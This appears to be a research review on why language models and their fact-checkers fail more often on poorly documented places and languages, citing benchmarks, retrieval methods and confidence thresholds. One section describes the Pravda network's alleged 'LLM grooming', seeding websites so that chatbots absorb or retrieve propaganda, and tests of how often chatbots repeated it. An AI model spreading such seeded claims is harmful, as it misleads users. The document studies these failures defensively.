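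*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás et al., 2025) tests how well models recall news events. It covers events between 2015 and April 2025, taken from Wikipedia's yearly pages on 22 countries and on the world as a whole. DeepSeek-V3 wrote questions from the sources cited on those pages and graded the answers of nine models. For 12 of the countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

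Some of the events happened after the models' training ended, so the researchers also looked at events before 2023 alone. The largest gap was still 40 points. Accuracy on these events correlated with a country's GDP at 0.73 but with its population at only 0.15, as one would expect if accuracy depends on what people publish rather than on how many people live in a country. The figures for single countries are rough, since only 31 of the English questions about the Congo concern events before 2023. All the events were notable enough for a Wikipedia list and had a source that was still online, so the gap is probably larger for events with less written about them.

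In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked 34 models for lists of facts, such as the nominees for an award, that human annotators had taken from Wikipedia tables. Answering from memory without extended reasoning, the best model scored 36.5% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. Models did worst on African and Asian content and best on South and North American content. South America's high ranking suggests that wealth isn't the whole explanation. But all the questions are in English, and 78% have North American sources, so the scores for other continents rest on much smaller samples.

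Gaps also appear between rich, English-speaking cities. Curran and colleagues turned 100 Reddit requests for legal advice into short scenarios and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. They asked three models from late 2024 to name and summarise a law that applied. Two lawyers then found each law online and compared its text with the summary.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
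|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The difference between national and state law in Sydney was even larger. The models cited Australia's national Fair Work Act 33 times, and about 39% of those answers contained a hallucination. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales 32 times and made a mistake every time. Curran and colleagues suggest that larger jurisdictions have more law-firm websites and blog posts about their laws, which would give a model more to learn from. How a place organises its law could also matter. The answers for Los Angeles cited 37 different laws, most often a few large Californian codes, while those for London cited 78.

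In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of five American cities. Across nearly a million queries, they could not match 31.1% of the suggestions to a real local restaurant. The share was higher where people made fewer visits and wrote fewer Yelp reviews. It was also higher in higher-income neighbourhoods after adjusting for other differences, so poverty is not the common factor. Because their method is itself a check against documents, a real restaurant missing from their reference database would count as invented, and such omissions may well be more common where there are few reviews.

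Newer models invented fewer restaurants. The share was 35.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 24.3% for GPT-6 Luna.

### Estimates across 30 languages

It is less clear that models hallucinate more in languages with little text online. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, applied FActScore to biographies in 19 languages and found differences in hallucination between languages with much and little training text. Since they checked the biographies against Wikipedia pages, some of those differences may come from the pages, as they did in Bengali. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, compared English, German, Danish and Icelandic and found consistently higher hallucination rates in the smaller languages, particularly Icelandic. The worst result came from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which hallucinated in up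 to 60% of its answers.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, found no such pattern in 30 languages. They trained a program to flag hallucinated tokens in the answers of 11 small open models, then corrected the count for the program's own errors:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated tokens that the program flags. If it flags 100 of 1,000 tokens with a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.8, the estimated hallucination rate is 8.75%. The models' average rates were between 7% and 12%. Sindhi, which has only about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate of any language (5.83%), and Hebrew had the highest (16.81%). The rates did not correlate with a language's share of Common Crawl or with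 its number of Wikipedia articles.

The choice of questions may explain this result. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used only Wikipedia articles with at least 2,000 characters and a record of collaborative editing, and every question had its answer in the article. In Sindhi, these requirements leave subjects that editors have covered well, which may also be well known in other languages. The study therefore suggests that a small language doesn't by itself raise the error rate on a well-covered subject, but it doesn't include subjects like the market town. The estimates are also less certain for small languages, because the team had human labels for only five languages, all large, and for the other 25 relied on hallucinations that GPT-4 had written.

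*TiEBe* gives some support to this reading. Translating its questions from English into the local language changed average accuracy by less than three points for 10 of 16 countries, but lowered it sharply for Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, where the questions were in Amharic and Tok Pisin.

### The Llama-3 audit and its sequel

*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) reports a figure that looks relevant but deserves little weight. Hung asked Llama-3 8B for eight statistics about AI, such as the number of patents granted, in each of 213 countries and territories. The model gave a number or fact in 11.4% of its answers and answered that it didn't know in 44.0%. Hung concluded that the model's knowledge was concentrated in richer countries.

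Hung did not check whether any of the numbers were correct, so the audit measures how often the model answered, not how accurately. The questions asked for 2025 figures, which may not have been in the model's training data, and there were only eight questions per country. Angola appears among both the 30 places with the most refusals and the 20 with the most answers. Hung did the work in a two-day hackathon and later called it methodologically flawed.

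The sequel, *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026), compared the answers of four larger models with about 2,990 known values and found the reverse regional pattern. The models came within 10% of the correct figure in 35.1% of answers about Africa and 24.4% of answers about Europe.

Hung attributes the reversal to the test and gives two reasons. The stronger is the choice of data. Figures on the computing power used to train AI models exist almost only for a few rich countries, and the tested models got only 1.8% of answers in that category right. The other reason is that a 10% margin favours countries with small values. Hung's example, which compares an error of 9% with one of 20%, doesn't show this, although values at or near zero may be easier for a model to guess. A regional comparison can therefore reverse when the questions differ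 between regions.

The sequel also found that the four models declined to answer less than 0.1% of the time, even though 71.8% of their answers were numbers outside the margin. Users could not have told from the models' behaviour which numbers to distrust.

### When the model and the checker fail together

Under "pass unless refuted", the share of a model's claims that are false and still reach the user is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the checker misses. The following figures are invented and assume that the checker never refutes a true claim.

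| | Well-documented subjects | Under-documented subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| False claims | 50 (5%) | 250 (25%) |
| False claims that the checker refutes | 40 (80%) | 75 (30%) |
| False claims that get through | 10 | 175 |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 1.0% | 18.9% |

The check removed false claims about both groups of subjects. The model had made five times as many false claims about under-documented subjects as about well-documented ones, and 17.5 times as many remained after the check.

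Most of this gap disappears in an overall figure. If under-documented subjects make up 5% of traffic, the number of false claims that get through per 1,000 is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 175, or about 18. That overall rate of 1.8% is low, but nearly half of those false claims come from the 5% of traffic on under-documented subjects. A developer who raised the catch rate for well-documented subjects from 80% to 90% would cut the overall rate by about a quarter without changing anything for users who ask about under-documented ones.

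Averages can also make the overall rate of undetected errors look lower than it is. Here the average error rate is 6% and the checker's average miss rate, weighted by traffic, is 22.5%. Multiplying them gives 1.35% instead of the actual 1.8%, because this treats model errors and checker misses as unrelated.

The real gap between catch rates for well-documented and under-documented subjects could be smaller or larger than the gap between 80% and 30%. None of the studies above measured both a model's error rate and a checker's catch rate for the same places. The restaurant study comes closest, because Chen and colleagues compared GPT-6 Luna with a version that could search the web. Search significantly reduced the share of invented restaurants in only two of the five cities. The two versions' rates correlated at 0.88 across neighbourhoods, so the version with search still tended to invent restaurants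 most often where the version without it did. Search was used to help write the answers, not to check them, but a checker would have been looking for the same missing pages. Results on the county questions in *LocalBench* also showed that search can leave many local errors in place.

A language model used as a checker may also rely on its own memory, as GPT-4 did when it checked biographies, and that memory is likely to be weakest on the same subjects as that of the model it is checking. A larger checker would know more, but by the formula for references it would still know less about rare topics than about common ones.

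Developers can look for signs of error without documents by repeating a question and checking how much the model's answer changes. Curran and colleagues asked each model each legal question ten times and evaluated the most frequent answer. The more often that answer had recurred word for word, the less likely it was to contain a hallucination (a correlation of −0.89). A developer could withhold unstable answers even when a search neither supports nor refutes them. However, models repeat some errors consistently, and this test would miss those.

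### Whether retrieval is the answer for rare topics

Smith and colleagues argue that larger models are a poor remedy for errors on the rarest topics and that retrieval, which bypasses the model's memory, is the right one. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural school-dropout prevention. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, which is still some 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

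The strongest argument for retrieval is that a model needs many documents to learn a fact reliably, while a checker needs only one. By the formula, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 220,000 works on a topic to reach a quality of 0.5. A search engine could answer many questions about rural school dropout from the 32 works that exist. Even if each work had only a 10% chance of turning up in a search, independent of the others, the chance of finding at least one would be 97%.

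In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page behind each question, and scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B went from 16.0% to 80.5%. Extended reasoning without the page added only 3.3 points for Claude. The smallest model, Ministral 3 3B, reached only 37.6% even with the page, so weak models can fail to use good evidence.

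Those gains depend on the page existing and the search finding it. If only one of the 32 works contains a particular finding about rural schools, the chance of retrieving it falls from 97% back to 10%. Every topic that Smith and colleagues tested had at least 32 works, so their data don't cover topics with none. They recommend retrieval based on earlier research and the models' poor recall of rare topics, but they did not test it.

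Their advice works very well for the tenancy law of New South Wales. The models were wrong about that law every time, but its full text is online, and a checker that opened the right section could correct them. The advice works badly for the cattle market because the market days are listed only in a printed newsletter. The restaurant study falls between these cases. Invented names almost disappeared when Chen and colleagues gave the models 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood and told them to choose ten, but the models could do that by copying names from the list, which someone had to compile first.

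## When the few available sources are wrong

A checker may need only one page to correct a model, but only if that page is right. On a well-documented subject, it can compare many pages, so a mistake on one seldom changes the verdict. But there may be only one or two pages about a market town's railway, and a single misprint can then decide whether the checker accepts a wrong opening date.

Suppose each page has a 20% chance of giving the wrong year, and the checker picks the year that most pages give. With one page, the checker is wrong 20% of the time. With three pages from separate sources, it is wrong about 10% of the time, even if every mistaken page gives the same wrong year. With eleven such pages, it is wrong about 1% of the time.

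Poor sources also make a "supported" verdict less reliable. The earlier comparison of a city and a district assumed that the checker finds spurious support for 2% of false claims in both places. If poor sources raised that share to 20% in the district, the checker would accept 40 of the 200 false claims along with 320 true ones, and the chance that a supported claim is true would fall from 98.8% to 89%. If the share reached 40%, it would equal the district's confirmation rate for true claims, and the verdict would no longer help distinguish true claims from false ones.

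### Copies and independent sources

Extra pages help only if their authors found the facts independently. Suppose a station opened in either 1911 or 1921, and each year is equally likely before the search. An author who researches the date gets it right 80% of the time, so a page by that author giving 1911 multiplies the odds in favour of 1911 by 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. A page copied from it gives 1911 whether that is right or wrong, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

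| Pages that give 1911 | Odds for 1911 | Chance that 1911 is right |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Three independent pages | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| One page and two copies of it | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A checker that mistakes the copies for independent pages will be 98.5% confident and wrong one time in five. Often nobody knows whether an author copied. If there is an even chance that a second page was copied from the first, the two will agree 90% of the time when the first is correct and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the first page is correct by only 1.5.

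Copying can make one source look like many. It is usually innocent, as when several newspapers print the same agency report. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, had about 150 sites in early 2025. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they only reposted material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) adds that the network relied heavily on machine translation and that some Wikipedia articles linked to its sites. A checker that found a claim on one of these sites and in a Wikipedia article citing that site would still have only one source.

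### Data voids

Some searches return mostly unreliable pages because few reliable ones exist. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for this problem. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) applies it to search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". The paper notes that far more people search for "basketball" than for "underwater basket weaving", and that far more content exists about basketball. Most voids are harmless until an event prompts many people to search for the term. Hardly anyone searches for the market town today, but if a crime there made national news, thousands of people might search for it before any reporter arrived.

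A data void differs from low coverage in that it depends on the query and may contain plenty of bad pages. Even a heavily reported war can have voids, because journalists don't write about every village. Invented events are especially likely to fall into one, since reliable outlets have no reason to report them except to debunk them.

### Deliberate seeding or missing information

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) argues that the network publishes for AI models rather than for human readers. This tactic, which researchers call "LLM grooming", could work by getting false claims into models' training text or into the pages that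 chatbots retrieve.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence of successful grooming. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on known false claims, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used such a site to support a claim.

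The citations came almost entirely from questions about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered, rather than from the three questions about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that gaps in reliable information explain the citations better than manipulation does. The results suggest that gaps matter, but they can't rule out deliberate seeding, because propaganda has the least competition on subjects that nobody else covers. Alyukov and colleagues also note that some voids may be artificial. The sample was small, and nearly all the citations came from Copilot. Gemini supported false claims most often but hardly cited the network, so citation counts are a poor guide to which chatbot users should distrust.

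NewsGuard's position is closer to theirs than the dispute suggests. In *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, its co-chief executive, Gordon Crovitz, blamed data voids. An article on Lawfare attributes some failures to the unintended effects of widely copied stories and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the models.

In another test, Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found only two links to Pravda network sites. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited sources attributed to the Russian state. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. In one case, ChatGPT cited an article by the state broadcaster RT that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and listed it alongside verified sources.

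The evidence that people intend to influence chatbots is stronger than the evidence that they have changed what models learn. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian organisation. The documents describe plans to influence search engines and chatbots through websites in several languages. At least three of the planned sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. Such documents can't show whether the plans worked, and Alyukov and colleagues warn that people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

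Some developers take precautions anyway. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the network's domains from the model's training data, citing an estimate that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. It also reports filtering Russian-language pages on certain topics, because Russian law suppresses content that contradicts the state's account. Thousands of pages written under that law can agree on a claim without having confirmed it independently.

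### What the 2026 tests found

The results of newer tests vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. The British think tank Demos studied claims from a sanctioned Russian influence operation. It collected 3,000 answers from five models, as the study's co-author Carl Miller describes in *AI Manipulation*. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

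GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) comes closest to testing the problem of thin evidence. GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote but mainstream outlets barely cover. It collected 128 answers about contested or false claims from each of two models. Each model repeated the claim in about 70% of its answers, but the two treated it differently. The shares below are calculated from GDI's published percentages.

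| Treatment of the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30% | 29% |
| Repeated it, but flagged or contradicted it | 42% | 14% |
| Repeated it without judgment | 8% | 23% |
| Presented it as true | 20% | 34% |

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. In one answer, Mistral said yes and named the Russian defence ministry as its source, with no caveat. Asked eight times, it gave four different kinds of answer, including that it had found no evidence for the claim. Claude reported the ministry's statement, noted that every report it had found, including the copies in the table above, went back to that statement, and said it could not find independent confirmation.

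GDI counts Claude's answer as a repetition, although the answer is close to "not enough evidence", which seems the right verdict. GDI is more certain, and says the mainstream media didn't cover the capture because it never happened. That may be true, but a lack of coverage of one village is much weaker evidence than Victoria had when no newspaper mentioned a war with Canada.

Chatbots did better on false stories that someone had already investigated. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. NewsGuard's researchers had written a fact-check of each story. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories roughly three-quarters of the time. They failed to challenge a story less often than the first page of search results did, while the AI summaries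 above those results failed more often.

The two tests used different models and scoring rules, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of a void. But NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

### Faulty text in small Wikipedia editions

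Sources can be wrong even when no one is spreading propaganda. In August 2020, readers discovered that one editor, an American teenager who did not speak Scots, had written more than 20,000 articles in the Scots Wikipedia, about a third of the edition. Much of the text was English with altered spelling. Scots speakers and other Wikipedia editors reviewed the articles and deleted most of them. The edition shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021.

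The main fault was in the language, so a checker could still have found correct dates and populations in some of those articles. The harm is clearer for a model learning Scots, which would have learned spellings and grammar that no Scots speaker uses.

Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers, and its Wikipedia once had some 1,500 articles. According to a magazine article, Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over the edition and deleted almost everything. Only one or two Greenlanders had contributed in two decades, and machine translation had often produced nonsense, according to a later proposal to close the edition.

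That article, MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, describes similar problems in other Wikipedia editions. Volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that between 40% and 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. For Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two-thirds of the pages longer than several sentences contained machine-translated passages. Neither estimate measures how many of the translations contain factual errors.

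Many people fear a loop in which a model learns a language partly from a poor Wikipedia edition, someone pastes the model's poor translations into that edition, and the next model learns from them. There is good evidence for the separate steps, since developers train on Wikipedia and editors have found large amounts of machine-generated text there. However, none of these sources measures how much the faulty articles have worsened later models, and developers can filter out those articles or find better text.

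A chatbot's error can also enter the sources later used to check it. Suppose someone translates the chatbot's answer about the market town, including the wrong opening date of 1911, and adds it to a small Wikipedia edition. A checker that later finds the article will count it as support for 1911. The article copies the chatbot's claim, so it doesn't make that date more likely to be right, but the checker can't detect the copying from the text.

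### When language editions disagree

Wikipedia's language editions can also contradict each other on well-known subjects. In a small pilot, *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared tables from nine articles, mostly about mountains, lakes and earthquakes, in English, German, Chinese, Italian and Dutch. It sorted the differences into wrong values, outdated values and missing information, but did not count how often each occurred.

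One example is the death rate on K2, the world's second-highest mountain. The Chinese table gives 29.5% and the Italian one 26.5%. The German table lists 80 deaths and 302 ascents, from which Cappa and colleagues infer a rate of 26.4%. Dividing 80 by 302 gives 26.49%, so the German and Italian tables agree after rounding. The Chinese figure may be wrong or may use an older count, since the ratio changes each climbing season.

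A checker that retrieved only the Chinese table would support a claim of 29.5%, and one that retrieved only the Italian table would refute it. A checker that retrieved both could not record the conflict using the usual three verdicts, and FActScore bases its formula on the assumption that sources don't conflict. The German table is the most useful because it gives the numbers behind the rate, so a checker can do the division itself.

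The cause of a disagreement between sources is sometimes easy to misread. The English edition gives Everest's height as 8,849 metres and another edition gives 8,848. The more likely cause is a survey announced in 2020, which put the height at 8,848.86 metres. Cappa and colleagues attribute the difference to the mountain's growth of about 2 millimetres a year, but at that rate a metre would take 500 years. A checker that treats the two figures as a contradiction would reject a claim that is right to within a metre.

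References can help settle such conflicts, but they are unevenly spread. In the nine articles, the English edition averaged 94.6 references per article, the German 31.8 and the Dutch 4.9. All five languages have large Wikipedias, so a checker comparing two small editions would probably have even fewer references to use.

Agreement between Wikipedia editions can confirm a claim when the editions draw on different sources. *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias* (Taylor, 2026) found that 2.3 million of the 5.4 million research publications it examined appear only in non-English editions, but the larger of these editions tended to cite a higher share of publications that no other edition used. Agreement between the English edition and a small one is therefore weaker evidence, especially if the small edition's article is a translation of the English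 one.

### Where corrections work

Editors, source ratings and cross-checking catch many errors. Editors removed the Scots articles once enough people had noticed them. English Wikipedia allowed faster deletion of suspected AI-written articles in August 2025, and in March 2026 it banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, except for copyediting and translation from other editions. But people have to enforce rules like these, and Greenlandic Wikipedia had one active administrator.

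Source ratings work best against sites that someone has already identified. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* reports that the company added two of its datasets to commercial models as guardrails. The models repeated none of a set of false Russian claims, while the ten leading chatbots had repeated them in a fifth of their answers. NewsGuard sells this data and tested it on claims already known to be false, so the result provides little evidence of how well the data would work against a new rumour on an unknown site.

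GDI also tested a blocklist of 191 sites. The blocklist reduced the number of Claude's searches that returned a listed site from 30 of 34 to 1. Claude's answers agreed with the false or contested claim 10 times in one condition and 13 times in the other, a difference too small to show any effect. Other pages may have carried the same claims, and blocking known publishers doesn't supply the missing reports that would contradict them.

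Adding a reliable page may do more. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles can greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data, according to NPR. Search can also find corrections that a user would miss. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that when a conspiracy theory had been debunked only in Turkish, a chatbot found the Turkish page and summarised it.

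Cross-checking becomes harder when careful publishers restrict access to their pages. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) points out that companies that respect the BBC's restrictions may find its journalism harder to retrieve than material from less protected sources. No rating service is likely to have assessed the enthusiast's website about the town's railway, and if its author misread the opening date, there may be no other page with the correct one.

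## Recognising thin evidence and adding local sources

When evidence is thin, developers can either design the checker to detect that its documents don't settle a claim and withhold a verdict, or add documents that do settle it. Withholding verdicts is cheaper, and developers can introduce it everywhere at once, but it leaves people who ask about small places with fewer answers.

### Whether the documents settle the question

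A search by meaning always returns the passages closest to the query, even if none of them contains the answer. The checker therefore needs to judge whether the passages are enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the text. In one of the paper's examples, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

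The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A page that misprints the station's opening date as 1911 is still sufficient to answer when it opened, so the test doesn't detect wrong sources. It does help when sources conflict, because the context is insufficient if one page gives 1911, another gives 1921 and nothing favours either date.

Joren and colleagues labelled 115 examples by hand, marking whether each text had enough information to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched their labels on 93.0% of them. It needed only the question and the text, so a checker can use this method without knowing the right answer in advance.

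They then used the automatic labels to study how 2024 models behaved. Retrieved text made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of that drop is welcome, since the documents answered many of the questions, but the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient.

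Blocking every answer given without sufficient context would be too strict, because the better models still got 35–62% of those questions right, mostly from memory. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict errors from both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence. Among the questions the models answered, this raised the share of correct answers by up to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain was smaller where the models did badly overall, and it vanished for Gemma 27B on a test where that model got only 18.4% right, so the method may not help much on subjects that models know little about.

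### Twelve models and 300 missing answers

Instructing a model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents do not contain the answer works poorly, at least with smaller models. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, tested this instruction on 12 open models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, using 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without. The best model, Phi-4, answered 40.0% of the questions with insufficient passages, and the worst answered 99.3%. Depending on the model, they also refused between 0.3% and 29.7% of the questions with sufficient passages.

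The same paper introduces RINSE, a program that judges the evidence before any model writes an answer. Its only inputs are the question and the retrieved passages. Three components each give a score:

- The content reader splits the question into short overlapping pieces and checks how well the passages cover each one.
- The span reader looks for a stretch of text that a question-answering model prefers to the option "no answer".
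- The third reader passes the question and the five most relevant passages through a small language model and measures how closely its internal state resembles those it has for sufficient evidence.

If the question is when the town's cattle market takes place, a page about the railway might mention the town but contain neither "cattle" nor "market". A page about the market's history might match every word and still not give a day of the week. The second reader should catch this sort of gap.

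Scores tend to rise with the number of passages, so RINSE subtracts the amount expected for a set of that size. It then puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them:

s = Σ (reader's score − expected score for that number of passages − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The metric is pairwise accuracy. Each pair has a sufficient and an insufficient example built from the same material, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the sufficient example scores higher. Random guessing scores 0.5. The table compares RINSE with GPT-6 Luna, given the prompt from *Sufficient Context*, and with Self-RAG, the best earlier method that runs locally.

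| Test set | What makes the evidence insufficient | RINSE | GPT-6 Luna | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | A question the passage doesn't answer | 0.684 | 0.799 | 0.752 |
| Recent Wikipedia text | A question the passage doesn't answer | 0.973 | 0.864 | 0.939 |
| HotpotQA | A needed passage replaced | 0.853 | 0.764 | 0.696 |
| MuSiQue | A needed passage replaced | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.759 |
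| NeoQA | A needed passage removed | 0.773 | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| IIRC | The set's own unanswerable questions | 0.926 | 0.813 | 0.688 |
| Average | | 0.837 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less secure than it looks from the averages. Luna answered only yes or no, so it tied on 26% to 57% of the pairs, and each tie counts as half. On IIRC, counting the passages alone scores 0.891. When Chen and colleagues kept only the IIRC pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 and Luna 0.774. On passages returned by ordinary search programs, RINSE averaged 0.813 and Luna 0.800.

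NeoQA is the closest of these tests to a question about the market town, because its news events are invented and no model could have learned about them in training. Four methods that judge the evidence from an answer the model has already written scored between 0.503 and 0.520 on it, barely better than guessing. RINSE's score of 0.773 suggests that a checker should examine the documents themselves when a model has learned nothing about the subject in training.

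RINSE did much worse at setting one cut-off for every question than at ranking two versions of the same example, which is an easier task. When used to screen questions before they reached the 12 models, it reduced the share they answered from 63.6% to 51.1% for questions with insufficient evidence, and from 86.1% to 78.3% for questions with sufficient evidence. Out of 300 questions of each kind, that means about 38 fewer unsupported answers and 23 fewer answers that the evidence could have supported.

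Models can also be trained to abstain. *Sufficient Context* reports that its trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent gains from such training come largely from better answers, and that models improve little at deciding when to decline.

None of these methods can show whether a document is missing from the collection or the search failed to find it, so a developer would still need an audit such as Re:CAP to decide whether to improve the search or look for new sources.

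### One confidence threshold for every language

Someone has to decide how high a score from a program like RINSE must be before the checker gives a verdict. The simplest choice is a single threshold for everyone. Nobody seems to have compared such thresholds across well-documented and poorly documented places, but several studies from 2026 compare them across languages.

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, gave three commercial models 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, and a request went to a person if the model's confidence was below 0.9. GPT-6 Luna correctly identified the request "hey siri what's the time" in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with confidence of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the system would have acted only on the English version. Luna reached the threshold for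 59% of English requests, 36% of Swahili ones and 27% of Javanese ones. It had correctly identified many of the requests that fell below the threshold. These made up 32% of all Swahili requests and 22% of all English ones.

Such a gap could arise because the requests were written in English and then translated into other languages, so Yao and colleagues also used requests that native speakers wrote in 16 African languages. English translations of these requests still cleared the threshold more often, by 25 to 33 percentage points among those the model understood in both languages.

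On other tasks, the same threshold lets through too many errors. *XDecideBench* (2026) used XNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, much as a checker does when it reads a passage. Thresholds chosen to keep errors near 5% in English gave error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French for the six models it could assess, and higher rates in languages with less text on the web. On voice-assistant requests, error rates stayed near 5%, but only 10.8% of one model's Swahili decisions met the threshold, compared with 46.8% of its English ones.

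Setting a separate confidence threshold for each language doesn't close the gap between English and other languages. When Yao and colleagues chose each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, the share of requests the models handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for other languages. A lower threshold helps only if the model's correct answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

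*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice exam questions in English and 16 African languages. To keep its error rate in an African language as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. With the same answers, it could have answered 50.8% if its confidence had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one. Adjusting the confidence figures to match the models' real accuracy made no difference, because it left the questions in the same order.

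Grimbly doesn't establish whether confidence works less well in those languages or the questions are just harder for the models. On a subset of the hardest English questions, chosen to match the accuracy in those languages, confidence ranked the answers about as poorly. Either way, confidence is less useful to people using the system in those languages.

### What regional thresholds cost

Conformal filtering can set regional thresholds for claims. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) summarises the original version, which Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024. A developer collects sample answers in which people have marked each claim as correct or incorrect, and a program scores each claim. For each answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that removes every incorrect claim, then chooses a final threshold high enough for about 90% of the sample answers. If new questions resemble the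 sample, an answer filtered this way will contain no false claims at least 90% of the time.

Removing every claim from an answer also satisfies this guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a retrieval-based version in which a claim scores highly when a retrieved document is relevant to the question and agrees with the claim. This version would give true claims about an under-documented town low scores and remove them, and the guarantee would still hold.

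The 90% is also an average, so good results for cities can offset bad ones for villages. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) uses data from Wikidata to aim for the same guarantee for popular and obscure topics. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set separate thresholds for groups of exam questions, sorted by subject and difficulty. With one overall threshold, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of questions changed. With separate thresholds, two of the three models stayed within the limit in all 500 trials on a science exam, but they answered 22 to 37 percentage points fewer questions. On a harder exam, one of those two models declined every question.

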